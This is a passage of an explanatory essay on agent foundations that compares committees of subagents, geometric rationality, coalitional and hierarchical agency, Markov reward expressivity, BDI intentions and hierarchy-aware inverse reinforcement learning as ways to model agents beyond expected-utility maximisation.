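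Wentworth treats other path-dependent agents in the same way. If a traveller prefers New York to Boston only when she has come from Washington, he splits "New York" into two states, one for each city she might have come from. But an observer who adds a hidden state after every surprise can fit a committee to nearly any history, just as one can write a utility function over whole histories. The model makes predictions only if the observer can identify the hidden state in advance, as with the traders' wealth.

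Wentworth hypothesised that human behaviour approximates the choices of a committee of maximisers, but left choice under uncertainty as an open problem. He has since changed his mind about whether such committees would last, and argues in *Why Not Subagents?* that they would do better by making deals that fill in their missing preferences. Missing preferences also don't show that an agent contains parts, since an agent without parts might never have formed a view about which option is better.

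### Harsanyi's theorem

A group of maximisers can also combine into a larger maximiser. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved that there is essentially one way to do this. Suppose that the parts and the whole all satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, and that the whole respects unanimity. In other words, it is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every part is, and prefers one whenever every part does. Then, apart from a constant, the utility function of the whole is a weighted sum:

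U = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ,

where uᵢ is the utility function of part i, and the weights wᵢ are not negative.

The idea of the proof is to describe each lottery by a list of n numbers, the expected utilities it gives the n parts. If two lotteries have the same list, every part is indifferent between them, so the whole must be indifferent too. The utility of the whole therefore depends only on the list. Mixing two lotteries half and half averages their lists, and it also averages the utility of the whole, because the whole maximises expected utility. A function that turns averages into averages has to be a weighted sum plus a constant.

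Such a whole has no gaps in its preferences, because the weights act as an exchange rate between its parts and no part has a veto. If a person weighted her two career standards equally, law and music would both be worth 6, and the smallest rise in either salary would make her prefer that career. If a pizza committee gave the pepperoni lover twice the weight of the mushroom lover, it would always swap mushroom for pepperoni.

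### A composite that prefers a coin flip

Suppose two subagents have to choose between outcomes X and Y. The first assigns utility 1 to X and 0 to Y, and the second assigns 0 to X and 1 to Y. If they flip a fair coin to decide, each has an expected utility of 1/2.

If the composite maximises the product of their expected utilities, X scores 1 × 0 = 0 and Y scores 0 × 1 = 0, but the coin flip scores 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, so the composite strictly prefers the coin flip to either certain outcome. No expected-utility maximiser can have this preference, because it values the coin flip at the average of its utilities for X and Y, which is never greater than both. With a weighted sum, for example, X is worth w₁, Y is worth w₂, and the coin flip is worth (w₁ + w₂)/2.

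The composite violates the independence axiom. It is indifferent between X and Y. Getting X for certain is equivalent to a lottery with two 50% chances of X. Replacing one of those chances with Y produces the coin flip, so independence requires the composite to be indifferent between X and the coin flip. Scott Garrabrant, who works on agent foundations, accepts this violation in *Geometric Rationality is Not VNM Rational* and rejects the axiom.

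The product rule comes from John Nash's theory of bargaining and assumes that both subagents get 0 if they fail to agree. Maximising a product gives the same choices as maximising a geometric mean, which explains Garrabrant's term "geometric rationality". *Unpacking Geometric Rationality* reports that Garrabrant justifies the rule as what a subagent would choose if it didn't know which subagent it was and took the geometric mean over the possibilities.

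Changing the options also affects the two rules differently. In the table, each pair of numbers gives the utilities of the first and second subagents, and every composite can use lotteries.

| Available outcomes | Product rule | Sum with weights 1 and 1 | Sum with weights 1 and 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | Fair coin flip | Indifferent | (0, 1) |
| (4, 0) and (0, 1) | Fair coin flip | (4, 0) | Indifferent |
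| (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.6) | (0.6, 0.6) | (0.6, 0.6) | (0, 1) |

In the last row, the product rule and the equally weighted sum give the same choice, so an observer who saw only choices with a good compromise might never notice the difference. In the second row, the first subagent's favourite has become four times as valuable to it. The equally weighted maximiser ignores the second subagent, while the product rule still gives each subagent its favourite half the time. An observer who had fitted fixed weights to earlier compromises would fail to predict this even split.

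Under the product rule, however, a composite that recalculated after every flip would flip the coin forever. If the coin selects X, the composite faces X for certain, which scores 0, while another flip would score 1/4. To act on a result, the composite has to keep the agreement it made before the flip, at the expense of the subagent that lost.

One reply is that the subagents can flip a coin once and still become a maximiser, by building an agent that maximises the winner's utility. More generally, any deal that leaves no way to make both subagents better off maximises some weighted sum of their utilities, so they can bargain over the weights and let an ordinary maximiser make the choices. If their options include enough compromises, they may not need a coin. The reply seems right if the subagents can foresee every choice they will face and trust each other to keep the deal.

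### Coalitional agency

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, doubts that subagents usually can. He proposes thinking of agents as coalitions of subagents that both cooperate and compete, each made of smaller subagents. He calls this *coalitional agency* and expects it to apply to minds, companies and countries.

Ngo objects to weighted sums mainly because they depend on subagents being honest about their utilities. Suppose two subagents each value only one option, the first valuing option A at 5 and the second valuing option B at 6. A composite agent that weights them equally picks B, unless the first subagent claims to value A at 10. Because each subagent gains by exaggerating, subagents would prefer *incentive-compatible* procedures, under which each does best by following the rules honestly. Ngo's standard example is cutting a cake by "I cut, you choose".

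He suggests that subagents might bargain over procedures instead of outcomes, because procedures also cover situations that nobody foresaw. They might use a prediction market to settle what they believe, auctions to decide whose plan to carry out, and votes to settle what they value. One possible voting rule selects each subagent's favourite with probability equal to its share of the votes. With two equal subagents, this again produces a coin flip.

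Ngo describes the proposal as vague and tentative. Critics have objected that if every agent consists of subagents, the division never ends. They also object that some useful agents seem to have no subagents, such as a chess program that searches through moves and scores positions with a fixed formula. Ngo replies that the division ends at parts with very narrow tasks, such as picking up a cup within the next second, which he is willing to treat as maximisers of a limited kind. This answers the first objection, but the chess program still counts against any claim that all agents are coalitions.

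Another critic of Ngo's argues that strong selection turns subagents into parts of a machine with one purpose, so a good coalition may stop looking like a coalition. The Portuguese man o' war, for example, is a colony of small, specialised organisms that people easily mistake for a single jellyfish. Ngo accepts that coalitions and ideal maximisers would behave alike if both planned well enough, but he expects realistic agents, including many that are much smarter than people, not to plan that well. A coalition can then benefit from a subagent that objects to a clever plan because similar plans usually fail, even if the subagent can't find the mistake.

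The same critic suggests that a coalition might choose a leader at random and become an ordinary maximiser. Ngo answers that this wastes opportunities for compromise. In the last row of the table, a random leader would give each subagent 0.5 on average, while the compromise gives each 0.6. His answer depends on such a compromise being available. If the best one were (0.4, 0.4), both subagents would do better on average with a random leader.

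### The same kind of object at every level

Jan Kulveit, who also studies agents made of agents, thinks the subject needs a mathematical theory comparable to game theory. In *Hierarchical Agency*, an edited conversation with the AI model Claude, he says the theory should use the same kind of object at every level, be expressive enough for real situations, and represent goals or intentions. He rejects a theory in which agents vote and the result is a contract, because a contract is not an agent and can't be a member of a larger group. He also wants the theory to cover conflicts between levels, such as when a company gains power at its employees' expense.

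For Kulveit, a group is an agent if treating it as one helps us predict it. A comment on his post gives a toy model in which, by one test, each of two players is an agent but the pair is not. Each player chooses heads, tails or a coin flip. A choice passes the test, and counts as intended, if some set of beliefs and some utility function would make it the single best choice. Flipping a coin can pass for one player, who may believe that the other will anticipate and exploit a predictable choice. If both players flip coins, the pair fails, because nobody outside the pair can exploit it and no utility function makes a mixture of results better than every result in the mixture.

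A formal model by Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, satisfies Kulveit's first requirement. Each agent i is a probability distribution Pᵢ over a finite set of outcomes, which represents both what it expects and what it favours. Its utility for outcome o is log Pᵢ(o). Lee and colleagues chose this measure because language models learn by maximising the log-probability of their training text. The composite multiplies its members' probabilities together after raising each to the power of a weight:

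P(o) = (1/Z) × P₁(o)^β₁ × … × Pₙ(o)^βₙ,

where the weights βᵢ add up to 1, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The result is another probability distribution, so it can join a larger composite. A member benefits from joining if its expected utility is higher under P than under its own distribution.

Lee and colleagues prove that members with different distributions can't all benefit when there are only two outcomes. If one member gives the first outcome a probability of 0.6 and another gives it 0.7, the composite's probability falls between the two, so the second member gets less of the outcome it favours. With three or more outcomes, all members can benefit. Suppose one member gives three outcomes probabilities of 0.09, 0.01 and 0.90, and another gives them 0.01, 0.09 and 0.90. With equal weights, the composite gives them about 0.03, 0.03 and 0.94. Each member's expected utility rises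 from about −0.36 to −0.32, because both get more of the outcome they agree on.

They also prove that a plain weighted average of the distributions, which amounts to picking one member at random to decide, never benefits everyone. Some groups can't benefit all their members under any weights. Even when an agent gains by joining a group, a subagent inside it may lose. For example, a person may gain by joining a hard-working team while the part of them that wants to sleep does not.

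This model is closer to Harsanyi's than one might expect from Ngo's criticisms of weighted sums. Taking logarithms of the formula for P shows that the composite's utility is a weighted sum of its members' utilities, plus a constant. Unlike an expected-utility maximiser, however, the composite samples outcomes from a distribution instead of always choosing the best one. Either member in the example would get a utility of about −0.11 by choosing the third outcome every time, which is better than anything it gets from joining.

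Lee and colleagues also show that any distribution that gives every outcome some probability can be split into any number of different subagents in many ways. They accept that these subagents need not correspond to identifiable parts of a neural network. Finding a set of subagents that reproduces a system's behaviour therefore reveals as little about what is inside the system as finding a utility function that does the same.

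## Whether such agents can be redescribed as expected-utility maximisers

Every agent described so far behaves exactly as if it were maximising expected utility for some utility function. One such function is defined over *histories*, which are complete records of what an agent observes and does. It assigns 1 to every history in which the agent always acts as it actually would, and 0 to all others. The agent's actual behaviour then has an expected utility of 1, the maximum possible.

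The two-door robot counts as an expected-utility maximiser if we assign utility 1 to histories in which it leaves by door A and 0 to histories in which it uses door B or the window. The same method works for the pizza committee, a car buyer who repeatedly pays to trade through the same cycle of cars, and a stone.

The utility function has to assign the 1 to whole histories rather than to single steps. Suppose a robot works for nine steps and switches itself off on the tenth. If it got 1 point for each step at which it acted as usual, it would collect 10 points. If it stayed on at the tenth step, it would lose that point but could then collect one for each of the next ninety steps. A robot that maximised this total would never switch itself off, so the function would not describe the original robot.

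### Why the construction predicts nothing

To write the function down, an observer must already know what the agent would do in every situation. Suppose the observer has watched the robot use door A on thirty mornings and wants to predict what it will do when the goal moves. One function gives 1 to histories in which the robot uses door A wherever the goal is. Another gives 1 to histories in which it uses door A until the goal moves and door B from then on. Both fit the thirty mornings, so the observer can't choose between them just by assuming that the robot maximises utility.

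The AI researcher Rohin Shah objected on these grounds to the idea that a coherent AI system must be goal-directed. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, defines goal-directed behaviour as consistently doing whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely. Every behaviour maximises some utility function, even the aimless twitching of a robot that does nothing else, so the existence of a utility function can't show that a system pursues a goal. Grace argues against Shah, but in her title she claims only a *force* towards goal-directed behaviour. That is a claim about the pressures on an agent, and it could be true even though a utility function can be constructed for any behaviour.

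The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem avoids this emptiness only if outcomes count as the same from one choice to the next. The Allais choices violate independence if "nothing" is the same outcome in both. An observer can still describe the agent as an expected-utility maximiser by separating ordinary "nothing" from "nothing, after turning down a certain $2,400". Suppose $2,500 has utility 100, $2,400 has 96, ordinary nothing has 0, and nothing after turning down the certain $2,400 has −50. In the first choice, the sure $2,400 is worth 96 and the gamble is worth 0.33 × 100 + 0.66 × 96 − 0.01 × 50 = 95.86, so the agent takes the sure money. In the second, the $2,400 gamble is worth 0.34 × 96 = 32.64 and the $2,500 gamble is worth 0.33 × 100 = 33, so the agent takes the $2,500 gamble.

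This redescription still makes some testable predictions, because the observer has to use the same −50 to predict the agent's other choices between certainty and risk. If the observer can invent new outcomes for every choice, the redescription fits any behaviour and can't be tested.

### What Markov rewards cannot express

The expected-utility model rules out behaviour only if we restrict what utility can depend on. If utility depends only on where the robot ends up and how few steps it takes, a robot that knows all the routes and still uses door A is not maximising it. But this restriction also excludes some ordinary aims, such as enjoying a walk that ends back at home or keeping a promise made last week.

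The reward in an MDP can depend on the current state and action at every step, but not on how the agent got there. Many reinforcement-learning researchers accept the *reward hypothesis*, which holds that all goals can be expressed as maximising the expected total of such a reward. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) tested this in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* by asking whether a designer with a task in mind can always find a reward function that will make a learning agent carry it out. They considered three ways to specify the task: as a set of acceptable policies, as a partial ranking of policies, or as a partial ranking of runs of a fixed length. For each, they proved that some tasks in some environments have no suitable reward function.

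An everyday version of one of their examples shows why. Alice wants a robot to use one door in the morning and the other in the evening, to spread the wear on the carpet, and she doesn't mind which comes first. Let the rewards for doors A and B be a₁ and b₁ in the morning, and a₂ and b₂ in the evening. The acceptable plans earn a₁ + b₂ and b₁ + a₂, and the unacceptable ones earn a₁ + a₂ and b₁ + b₂. Both pairs sum to a₁ + a₂ + b₁ + b₂, so the acceptable plans can't both earn more than both of the others. Any reward that makes the two acceptable plans optimal also makes the unacceptable ones optimal.

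The difficulty disappears if the state includes the door used that morning, because the reward can then be 1 for using a different door in the evening. As with Rosie's intention, though, the observer has to know which part of the agent's past to include.

Abel and colleagues give another, less troubling example, an environment in which the agent never reaches one of the two states, so no reward can make one policy better than another that differs only in that state. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) makes the same observation about this counterexample. It doesn't matter to an observer who only wants to predict what the agent does, though it might matter to someone who plans to change the environment.

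Inexpressible tasks don't seem to be rare. Abel and colleagues gave an efficient algorithm that either finds a suitable reward function or shows that none exists. They ran it on random sets of acceptable policies, 200 for each setting, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some sets had no reward function that made exactly those policies optimal. The share of sets that had one fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. They caution that such trends may depend on the environments they chose.

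They also proved that a task can have a suitable reward function in each of several environments even when no single function works in all of them. This result matters more for prediction than the others, because an observer might find one reward function that fits an agent perfectly in the laboratory and another that does so in the office, when no single function fits both.

Using several rewards removes the limit on sets of acceptable policies. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) shows that for any set of deterministic policies, some multidimensional reward characterises it. For the carpet, Alice could count uses of door A and door B separately and require at least one of each. An agent with these requirements is closer to a committee, or to a satisficer with two targets, than to a maximiser of one total.

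### From intentions to policies and back

If an agent's internal structure is known, a translation into decision theory can do more than restate its behaviour. In *On the relationship between MDPs and the BDI architecture*, Simari and Parsons (2006) translated in both directions between a BDI agent's intentions and an MDP's policies. In their paper, an intention is a state that the agent has committed to reaching, and its plan is a fixed sequence of actions for reaching it. A plan *obeys* a policy if, in every state the plan passes through, its next action is the one the policy gives.

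Three of their propositions say when a BDI agent's plans obey an optimal policy:

- In a world that the agent can fully observe and where actions never fail, they do so if the agent always selects the intention with the highest reward and then the plan with the highest reward.
- Where actions can fail, they do so if the agent selects both its intentions and its plans so as to maximise expected utility.
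- Where the agent can't observe everything, the same holds once we replace states of the world with probability distributions over them.

All three assume that agent and policy break ties in the same way and, more importantly, that the agent selects the right goal before it has evaluated any plan. Suppose a robot loses 1 point per step and can fetch either a book worth 10 points that is 9 steps away or a letter worth 8 points that is 2 steps away. Its net score would be 1 for the book and 6 for the letter. A robot that picked the more valuable item before planning its route would fetch the book. To pick the letter, it must already have planned both routes to know how long they are.

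Simari and Parsons' propositions show that having intentions does not prevent an agent from behaving optimally. But the optimality comes from the assumption about how the agent selects its goals. A real BDI agent selects goals first to avoid planning for all of them, and Simari and Parsons give this as the reason why BDI agents struggle to behave optimally.

In the other direction, a fourth proposition is that their algorithm turns a set of plans into a policy that follows them. For a two-step plan of unit value, the algorithm assigns the values 1, 2 and 3 to the states along the way and 0 to all others. A standard method for solving MDPs then spreads these values to the remaining states, so that an agent knocked off the path can use them to return. The values guide the agent but don't measure how much it wants to be halfway to its goal.

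This can work only if the plans never require different actions in the same state. Simari and Parsons also call the policy a "snapshot", which may no longer be valid once the agent changes its intention. They suggest a complete translation that works out which intention the agent would adopt in each possible state. It needs no rewards, but they concede that it would take at least as much computation as solving the MDP directly. It also assumes that the state determines the intention, which isn't true of two copies of Rosie in front of the same terminal with different commitments.

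### Intentions from decision trees

A BDI agent can also use decision theory to form its intentions. In *Deliberation and its Role in the Formation of Intentions*, first presented in 1991, Rao and Georgeff (2013) start from a decision tree, a diagram that branches wherever the agent makes a choice or chance intervenes. They copy the tree once for each way that chance might turn out and remove the chance points from every copy. Each copy then represents a possible world containing only the agent's choices and their payoffs, and has a probability taken from the original tree.

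Their example is Phil, a member of the US House of Representatives, who is sure to keep his seat if he stands again. Keeping it is worth 200, winning a Senate seat 300, and losing the Senate race 100. He can commission an opinion poll first, and the chance that a majority will approve of his move to the Senate is 0.42. Standing for the Senate has the higher expected value when his chance of winning, p, is more than one half, since 300p + 100(1 − p) then exceeds 200.

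If Phil maximises expected value, he intends to hold the poll, then stand for the Senate if the answer is yes and the House if it is no. If he instead picks the option with the best worst case, he intends to stand for the House whatever the poll result. Rao and Georgeff prove that when a decision procedure picks out a best plan from the tree, the corresponding BDI agent intends to keep that plan available. So a BDI agent can maximise expected value or follow another rule.

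The result takes the tree as given. Phil believes he could retire, but he doesn't seriously consider it, so the tree has no branch for it. If he had already decided to stand for the Senate, the tree would have no branch for the House either. To predict Phil with expected utility, an observer needs to know which options his earlier intentions have removed as well as how he values the rest.

### Acting as if to achieve the most goals

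Some agents are defined without numbers. In Dastani and van der Torre's *Wat is a Joint Goal?*, an agent has rules for what it believes and desires under which conditions, and a strict order of priority among its desires. A desire is *unreached* if its condition holds and the thing desired doesn't follow from what the agent expects. To compare two decisions, the agent looks at the most important desire that only one of them leaves unreached.

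Suppose a woman wants a dog, and would want a garden if she had a dog. She can't have a garden, and this conditional desire has higher priority than her desire for a dog. One of their abstract examples has this structure, and the agent decides against the equivalent of the dog. Getting the dog would satisfy one desire but create a more important one that she couldn't satisfy.

Dastani and van der Torre say in their introduction that such agents act as if they maximise the set of goals they achieve. Their theorems are about the joint goals of groups, and also require negative goals, which are states to avoid. Having a dog becomes a negative goal for the woman. They prove that a decision is feasible if and only if it achieves some feasible set of positive and negative goals. This result resembles the construction with 1s and 0s because it takes the goals from what the decision achieves, but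 it is less empty because the goals have to come from the agent's own desires.

When outcomes are certain, we can represent these preferences with a utility function by giving unreached desires penalties of 1, 2, 4 and so on, from lowest priority to highest. The woman loses 1 without the dog and 2 with it, because she then has no garden. But the theory contains no probabilities, so we can't use it to work out whether she would get the dog if that still left her a 60 per cent chance of a garden. With penalties of 1 and 2 she would, since her expected loss would be 0.4 × 2 = 0.8, which is less than the 1 she loses without the dog. With penalties of 1 and 10, which fit her choices under certainty just as well, she wouldn't, since her expected loss would be 4.

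### Fitting a utility function to the two-door robot

The robot that solves "leave the room" without considering what comes next takes 11 steps through door A when it could take 7 through door B. An observer who assumes that the robot maximises expected utility can explain this by supposing that it dislikes door B. If the penalty for using door B is equivalent to p extra steps, that route counts as 7 + p steps, so any p above 4 reproduces the robot's choice.

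A penalty of 5 also works fairly well when the goal moves. If the goal is *a* steps beyond door A and *b* steps beyond door B, this maximiser uses door A as long as 2 + a is less than 4 + b + 5, or a − b is less than 7. An observer who tried only goals within that range would find no errors. But the robot uses door A for every goal, and with any finite penalty the maximiser will switch to door B when a − b is large enough.

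Now suppose the robot's library has a separate recipe for collecting parcels, which goes through door B. A parcel is 1 step beyond door B and 6 steps beyond door A, so fetching it takes 5 steps through door B and 8 through door A. The robot uses door B. A maximiser would do this only if 5 + p were less than 8, which means p must be below 3, but the first observation required p to be above 4. No fixed penalty on door B fits both observations.

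The observer could let the penalty depend on the errand, with 5 for the goal and 0 for parcels. These penalties fit the robot's behaviour, but they duplicate the information about doors in the plan library, and the observer can't use them to predict which door the robot will use for a third errand. The hierarchical model does somewhat better because, although it also needs the recipe for parcels, it predicts that the robot will use the nearest door for any errand without a recipe.

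### Counting the cost of thinking

Defenders of the maximiser can reply that the observer has left something out of the sum. Working out a route takes time and effort, and perhaps a hierarchy is simply what maximising looks like when thinking has a cost. Rao and Georgeff mention early work by Russell and Wefald that treated computations as actions with utilities of their own. An agent of this kind picks the way of planning, m, with the highest value of

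E[utility of the actions that m leads to] − cost of m.

This explains the robot's behaviour better than a dislike of door B does. Suppose the goal is equally likely to be 9 steps beyond door A and 3 beyond door B, or the reverse. If the robot always uses the nearest door, it walks 11 or 5 steps, an average of 8. If it compares the complete routes and takes the shorter one, it walks 7 or 5, an average of 6. The nearest door is therefore the better policy if comparing routes takes more effort than walking 2 steps. The recipe for parcels is already in memory and takes no effort to use, so the robot follows it through door B. The effort of comparing routes, a single number, accounts for both observations.

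It also makes a new prediction. Suppose the goal is 30 steps beyond one door and 3 beyond the other, with both arrangements equally likely. Going through the nearest door then takes 32 or 5 steps in total, and going through the better door takes 7 or 5. Comparing the doors now saves 12.5 steps on average, so a maximiser that counts comparing as equivalent to 3 steps should start doing it, but the robot won't, because its subtask doesn't refer to the goal.

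| Errand | The robot uses | Maximiser with a penalty of 5 on door B | Maximiser that pays 3 to compare routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal 9 beyond A, 3 beyond B | A | A | A |
| Goal 3 beyond A, 9 beyond B | A | A | A |
| Parcel, with a stored recipe | B | A | B |
| Goal 30 beyond A, 3 beyond B | A | B | B |

Someone could still save the defence in the last row by saying that the designer did the maximising, not the robot. If most goals were close when the designer wrote the subtask, ignoring them was a sensible simplification. This seems the most plausible version of the argument, and it fits Pollock's suggestion to optimise an agent's design instead of each of its choices. But it changes what the model predicts, because the robot's behaviour now depends on the errands its designer expected. An observer who knows only the present errand and the present costs will predict that behaviour incorrectly.

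The argument also needs a limit on what counts as a cost. One common formula charges an agent for departing from its habits. If q(a) is the probability that habit gives to action a, the agent chooses probabilities p(a) that maximise

Σ p(a) × U(a) − (1/β) × Σ p(a) × log(p(a)/q(a)),

where a larger β makes thinking cheaper. The best choice makes p(a) proportional to q(a) × exp(β × U(a)). With utilities of −11 and −7 for the two doors and β at 0.25, a robot with no habit uses door B about 73 per cent of the time. If habit sends it through door A 99 per cent of the time, it uses door B only about 3 per cent of the time.

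If the observer can choose the habit freely, however, the formula can fit any recorded probabilities p(a) with any utility function, as long as every action has a nonzero probability. The observer only has to set q(a) proportional to p(a) × exp(−β × U(a)). A robot that nearly always uses door A could then be described as either loving or hating door A. The same problem arises if the observer can freely choose how much effort it takes to consider each option. The observer could say that the robot ignores the window because thinking about windows takes a lot of effort, and could say something similar about every other option it overlooks.

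The defence is therefore only as strong as the independent evidence about the resources that planning uses. Planning time, memory and the number of possibilities searched are all measurable, at least in a machine. For example, anyone can count the extra sequences that Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez's robot would have to consider in a longer search, without inferring the number from its behaviour. If an agent started planning steps jointly when the search needed fewer resources or the stakes rose, that would be good evidence that it was weighing those resources against the stakes.

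### Measuring the fit

Researchers have tried to treat the question as a matter of degree. In 2018, Orseau and colleagues proposed a measure that compares describing a system as an agent that pursues a goal with describing it as a device that merely responds to its inputs. According to *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024), the measure infers possible reward functions from the system's behaviour and calculates the probability that the "agent” description is the better one. The approach follows the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that whether a system is a goal-directed agent depends only on how well that description works. Orseau and colleagues tested the measure only in small grid worlds.

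Xu and Rivera wanted something easier to compute. They imagine two ways of generating a policy. One picks a policy completely at random. The other picks a reward function at random and then finds a nearly optimal policy for it. The score of a policy π is

G(π) = P(π | random reward) ÷ P(π | random policy).

In an environment with 10 states and 4 actions, for example, there are 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, policies that give one action for each state. If a policy turns up once in every 10,000 draws of a random reward, its score is about 105. A policy that is optimal for very few reward functions scores close to 0. The measure avoids the problem with the 1s and 0s because it depends on how many reward functions of a limited type support the behaviour, not on whether one exists.

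They estimated the score by training classifiers to tell the two sources apart. In one experiment, they generated 10,000 environments of that size, solved half of them for random rewards and assigned random policies to the rest. The most informative feature was whether the policy ever made the agent stay where it was. Policies that the classifiers rated as more goal-directed stayed put less often and kept more states within reach. A neural network did no better than a simple statistical model.

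Xu and Rivera also tried the idea on Llama-2-7B, a language model from Meta. They trained some copies on full solutions to mathematics problems and others on only one or ten randomly chosen words or word fragments from each solution. Their classifier, which examined the models' internal activity, generally put the copies in the right order, even on a second set of problems. They regard this result as preliminary. The classifier detected how a model had been trained, and inferring from this whether the model pursues goals requires a further argument.

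A high score on such a measure would not settle whether an agent plans hierarchically. In an environment where the only errand is to reach the goal, the two-door robot's policy is optimal for a reward that penalises door B, so the robot would score well. A more direct test is to fit a utility function to the agent's behaviour in some situations and see how well it predicts the agent's behaviour in others. In the table above, the maximiser with a fixed penalty matches the robot on two of the four errands, and the one that loses utility by comparing routes matches it on three.

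Even a utility function that predicts well may describe an agent badly. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues criticise the standard theory as a description of people because preferences leave out much of what people's values mean to them, and because a utility function ignores the possibility that some values can't be compared. An observer of the person choosing between law and music could give both careers a utility of 6, add some random error, and predict that people like her will choose each about half the time. That might be accurate for a large group, and a small rise in the legal salary might shift the predicted share only slightly. But the observer would be attributing her failure to be moved by the rise to random error, when it is part of how she values the two careers.

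## What an observer gets wrong by assuming expected-utility maximisation

The observer who gives law and music a utility of 6 each and adds some random error is using a simple version of *inverse reinforcement learning*, a standard method for inferring an agent's reward function from its observed behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell formalised it in 2000. Some researchers use it to make a machine imitate an expert, and a wrong reward function is harmless if it leads to the right behaviour. Others use it to find out what a person values so that a machine can help. A wrong reward function is more serious in this case, because the machine may pursue it in situations the person never faced.

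### The usual model of choice

To get from behaviour to rewards, an observer has to assume something about how rewards lead to behaviour. The simplest assumption is that the agent always takes the best action. A common alternative allows for mistakes but makes better actions exponentially more likely:

P(a | s) = exp(β × Q(s, a)) ÷ Σ exp(β × Q(s, a′)),

where Q(s, a) is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts optimally afterwards, and the sum runs over all available actions a′. When β is 0, the agent picks at random. The larger β is, the more reliably it picks the best action. Researchers call such an agent *Boltzmann-rational*. It is the agent from the previous section that pays for departing from its habits, in the special case where habit favours no action over another.

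Suppose a driver goes to the station via her workplace, which takes 12 minutes. The direct route takes 10, but she never considers it, because she knows the way to work and the way on from there. An observer has two hypotheses. Under the first, she only wants to save time, and each minute has a reward of −1. Under the second, she also enjoys the streets near her workplace, enough to make up for 4 minutes of driving. If β is 0.5, the route via her workplace has a probability of 1 ÷ (1 + e) ≈ 0.27 under the first hypothesis and 0.73 under the second.

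Every trip therefore multiplies the odds in favour of the second hypothesis by about 2.7. An observer who began by thinking the first hypothesis 100 times as likely as the second will favour the second after five trips. After ten, the observer will think the second about 220 times as likely as the first, although the driver cares only about time.

Lowering β doesn't fix this, because the model treats mistakes as random. However low β is, the model predicts that a driver who only wants to save time will take the slower of two routes at most half the time, but this driver takes it every time.

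### Inferring the goals of hierarchical planners

Cundy and Filan (2018), in *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tested a model of people who choose among stored skills. In their example, someone crosses a city by taxi because taxis and walking are the methods that have worked before. Borrowing a friend's bicycle might be faster, but the person never thinks of it. An observer using the standard model might conclude that this person likes sitting in taxis.

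In Cundy and Filan's model, the agent chooses among options, from single actions to multi-step skills. It follows the exponential formula, except that the value of an option takes into account that the agent's later choices will also be noisy. The observer sees each turn a driver makes but not whether she decided on the turns one at a time. To find how likely the actions are under a reward function R, the observer adds up every sequence of options that could have produced them:

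P(actions | R) = Σᵢ P(actions | option sequence i) × P(option sequence i | R).

Suppose the driver goes straight on at three junctions, although turning off at the first would be quicker. Assume that at the first junction, a driver with her skills who only wanted to save time would turn off with probability 0.5, go straight on for one junction with probability 0.2, and start the skill "drive to work", which takes her straight on at all three, with probability 0.3. If she instead decides at each junction separately, and goes straight on with probability 0.2 each time, the probability of taking this route is 0.2³ = 0.008. The skill adds 0.3, so the route has a total probability of about 0.31. An observer who left out the skill would find her route very unlikely for someone in a hurry, and would look for another motive.

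The first test used a taxi world that Dietterich introduced with MAXQ. A taxi moves around a 5 by 5 grid, collects a passenger at one of four landmarks and takes them to their destination. Each move has a reward of −1, a failed attempt to pick up or drop off the passenger −10, and a successful delivery 20. In Cundy and Filan's version, the taxi can enter up to five of the squares without a penalty, perhaps because there is little traffic or the driver likes them, and the observer has to work out which. Cundy and Filan count about 6.7 million candidate reward functions, which seems to treat different orderings of the same squares as separate, since there are only 68,406 ways to choose up to five squares out of 25.

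The simulated driver had skills that were useful but not quite right for the job, such as driving to a square next to a landmark. As the number of trips increased, an observer who knew these skills remained confident in the true reward function, while an observer using the standard method became increasingly confident that the true reward function was wrong. More data also made the inference worse in the example of the driver who went by way of her workplace.

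In a harder version, the observer knew only that the driver had up to three skills, each for reaching one of 16 squares near the landmarks. After five trips, Cundy and Filan's method gave the true reward function a probability of 0.55, compared with less than 0.03 for the standard method. The test favoured their method, because the simulated driver planned exactly as the method assumes and these figures were calculated with the correct value of β. It shows that ignoring an agent's skills can make the inference badly wrong, but not how often this happens with people.

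Cundy and Filan took their human data from Wikispeedia, an online game in which players try to get from one Wikipedia article to another by following as few links as possible. They predicted each player's target from the first part of the path. They modelled each player as having skills for reaching the articles that came up most often in past games, such as "United States" and "Europe". The model fitted the games best with about 150 such skills.

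The model had to distinguish the player's real target from a random article the same number of links away. It was right 62 per cent of the time on average without the skills and 66 per cent with them. Guessing would be right half the time, so the skills increased the model's advantage over guessing by a third. An earlier method that used hand-designed features, many based on the articles' text, still did better.

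This is a modest gain, and the task was easier than finding out what someone values, because each player wanted to reach a single article and the only uncertainty was which one.

Cundy and Filan think "daunting problems" remain before the method could be used more widely. If an agent can use a skill to reach m places, each from n other places, there are nᵐ possible sequences of options. With ten destinations and five starting points for each, that is almost 10 million. The observer can safely discard unlikely sequences only if the model of the person is already very good. The observer may also have to infer which skills the person has. Cundy and Filan's way of doing this worked for up to three skills in the taxi world, but they say it would not scale to the 150 in Wikispeedia.

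An observer can also copy a hierarchical planner's behaviour without finding out how it plans. In *Discovering Hierarchies Using Imitation Learning from Hierarchy Aware Policies*, Deshpande, Harshavardhan and Ravindran (2018) studied an algorithm that infers options from an expert's actions alone. On small grids, most of the inferred options ended after one or two steps. The algorithm imitated the expert more closely when the expert used hand-written options than when it used none, but the inferred options did not look much like the expert's.

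### The robot that turned on the radio

Stuart Armstrong, who studies how to infer human values, describes a robot much like Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez's. It has to put object A into storage. The top level of its plan is to grip A, but the next level down detects that object B is in the way. A still lower level handles gripping B, but it turns on a radio first. The robot then moves B aside and puts A away.

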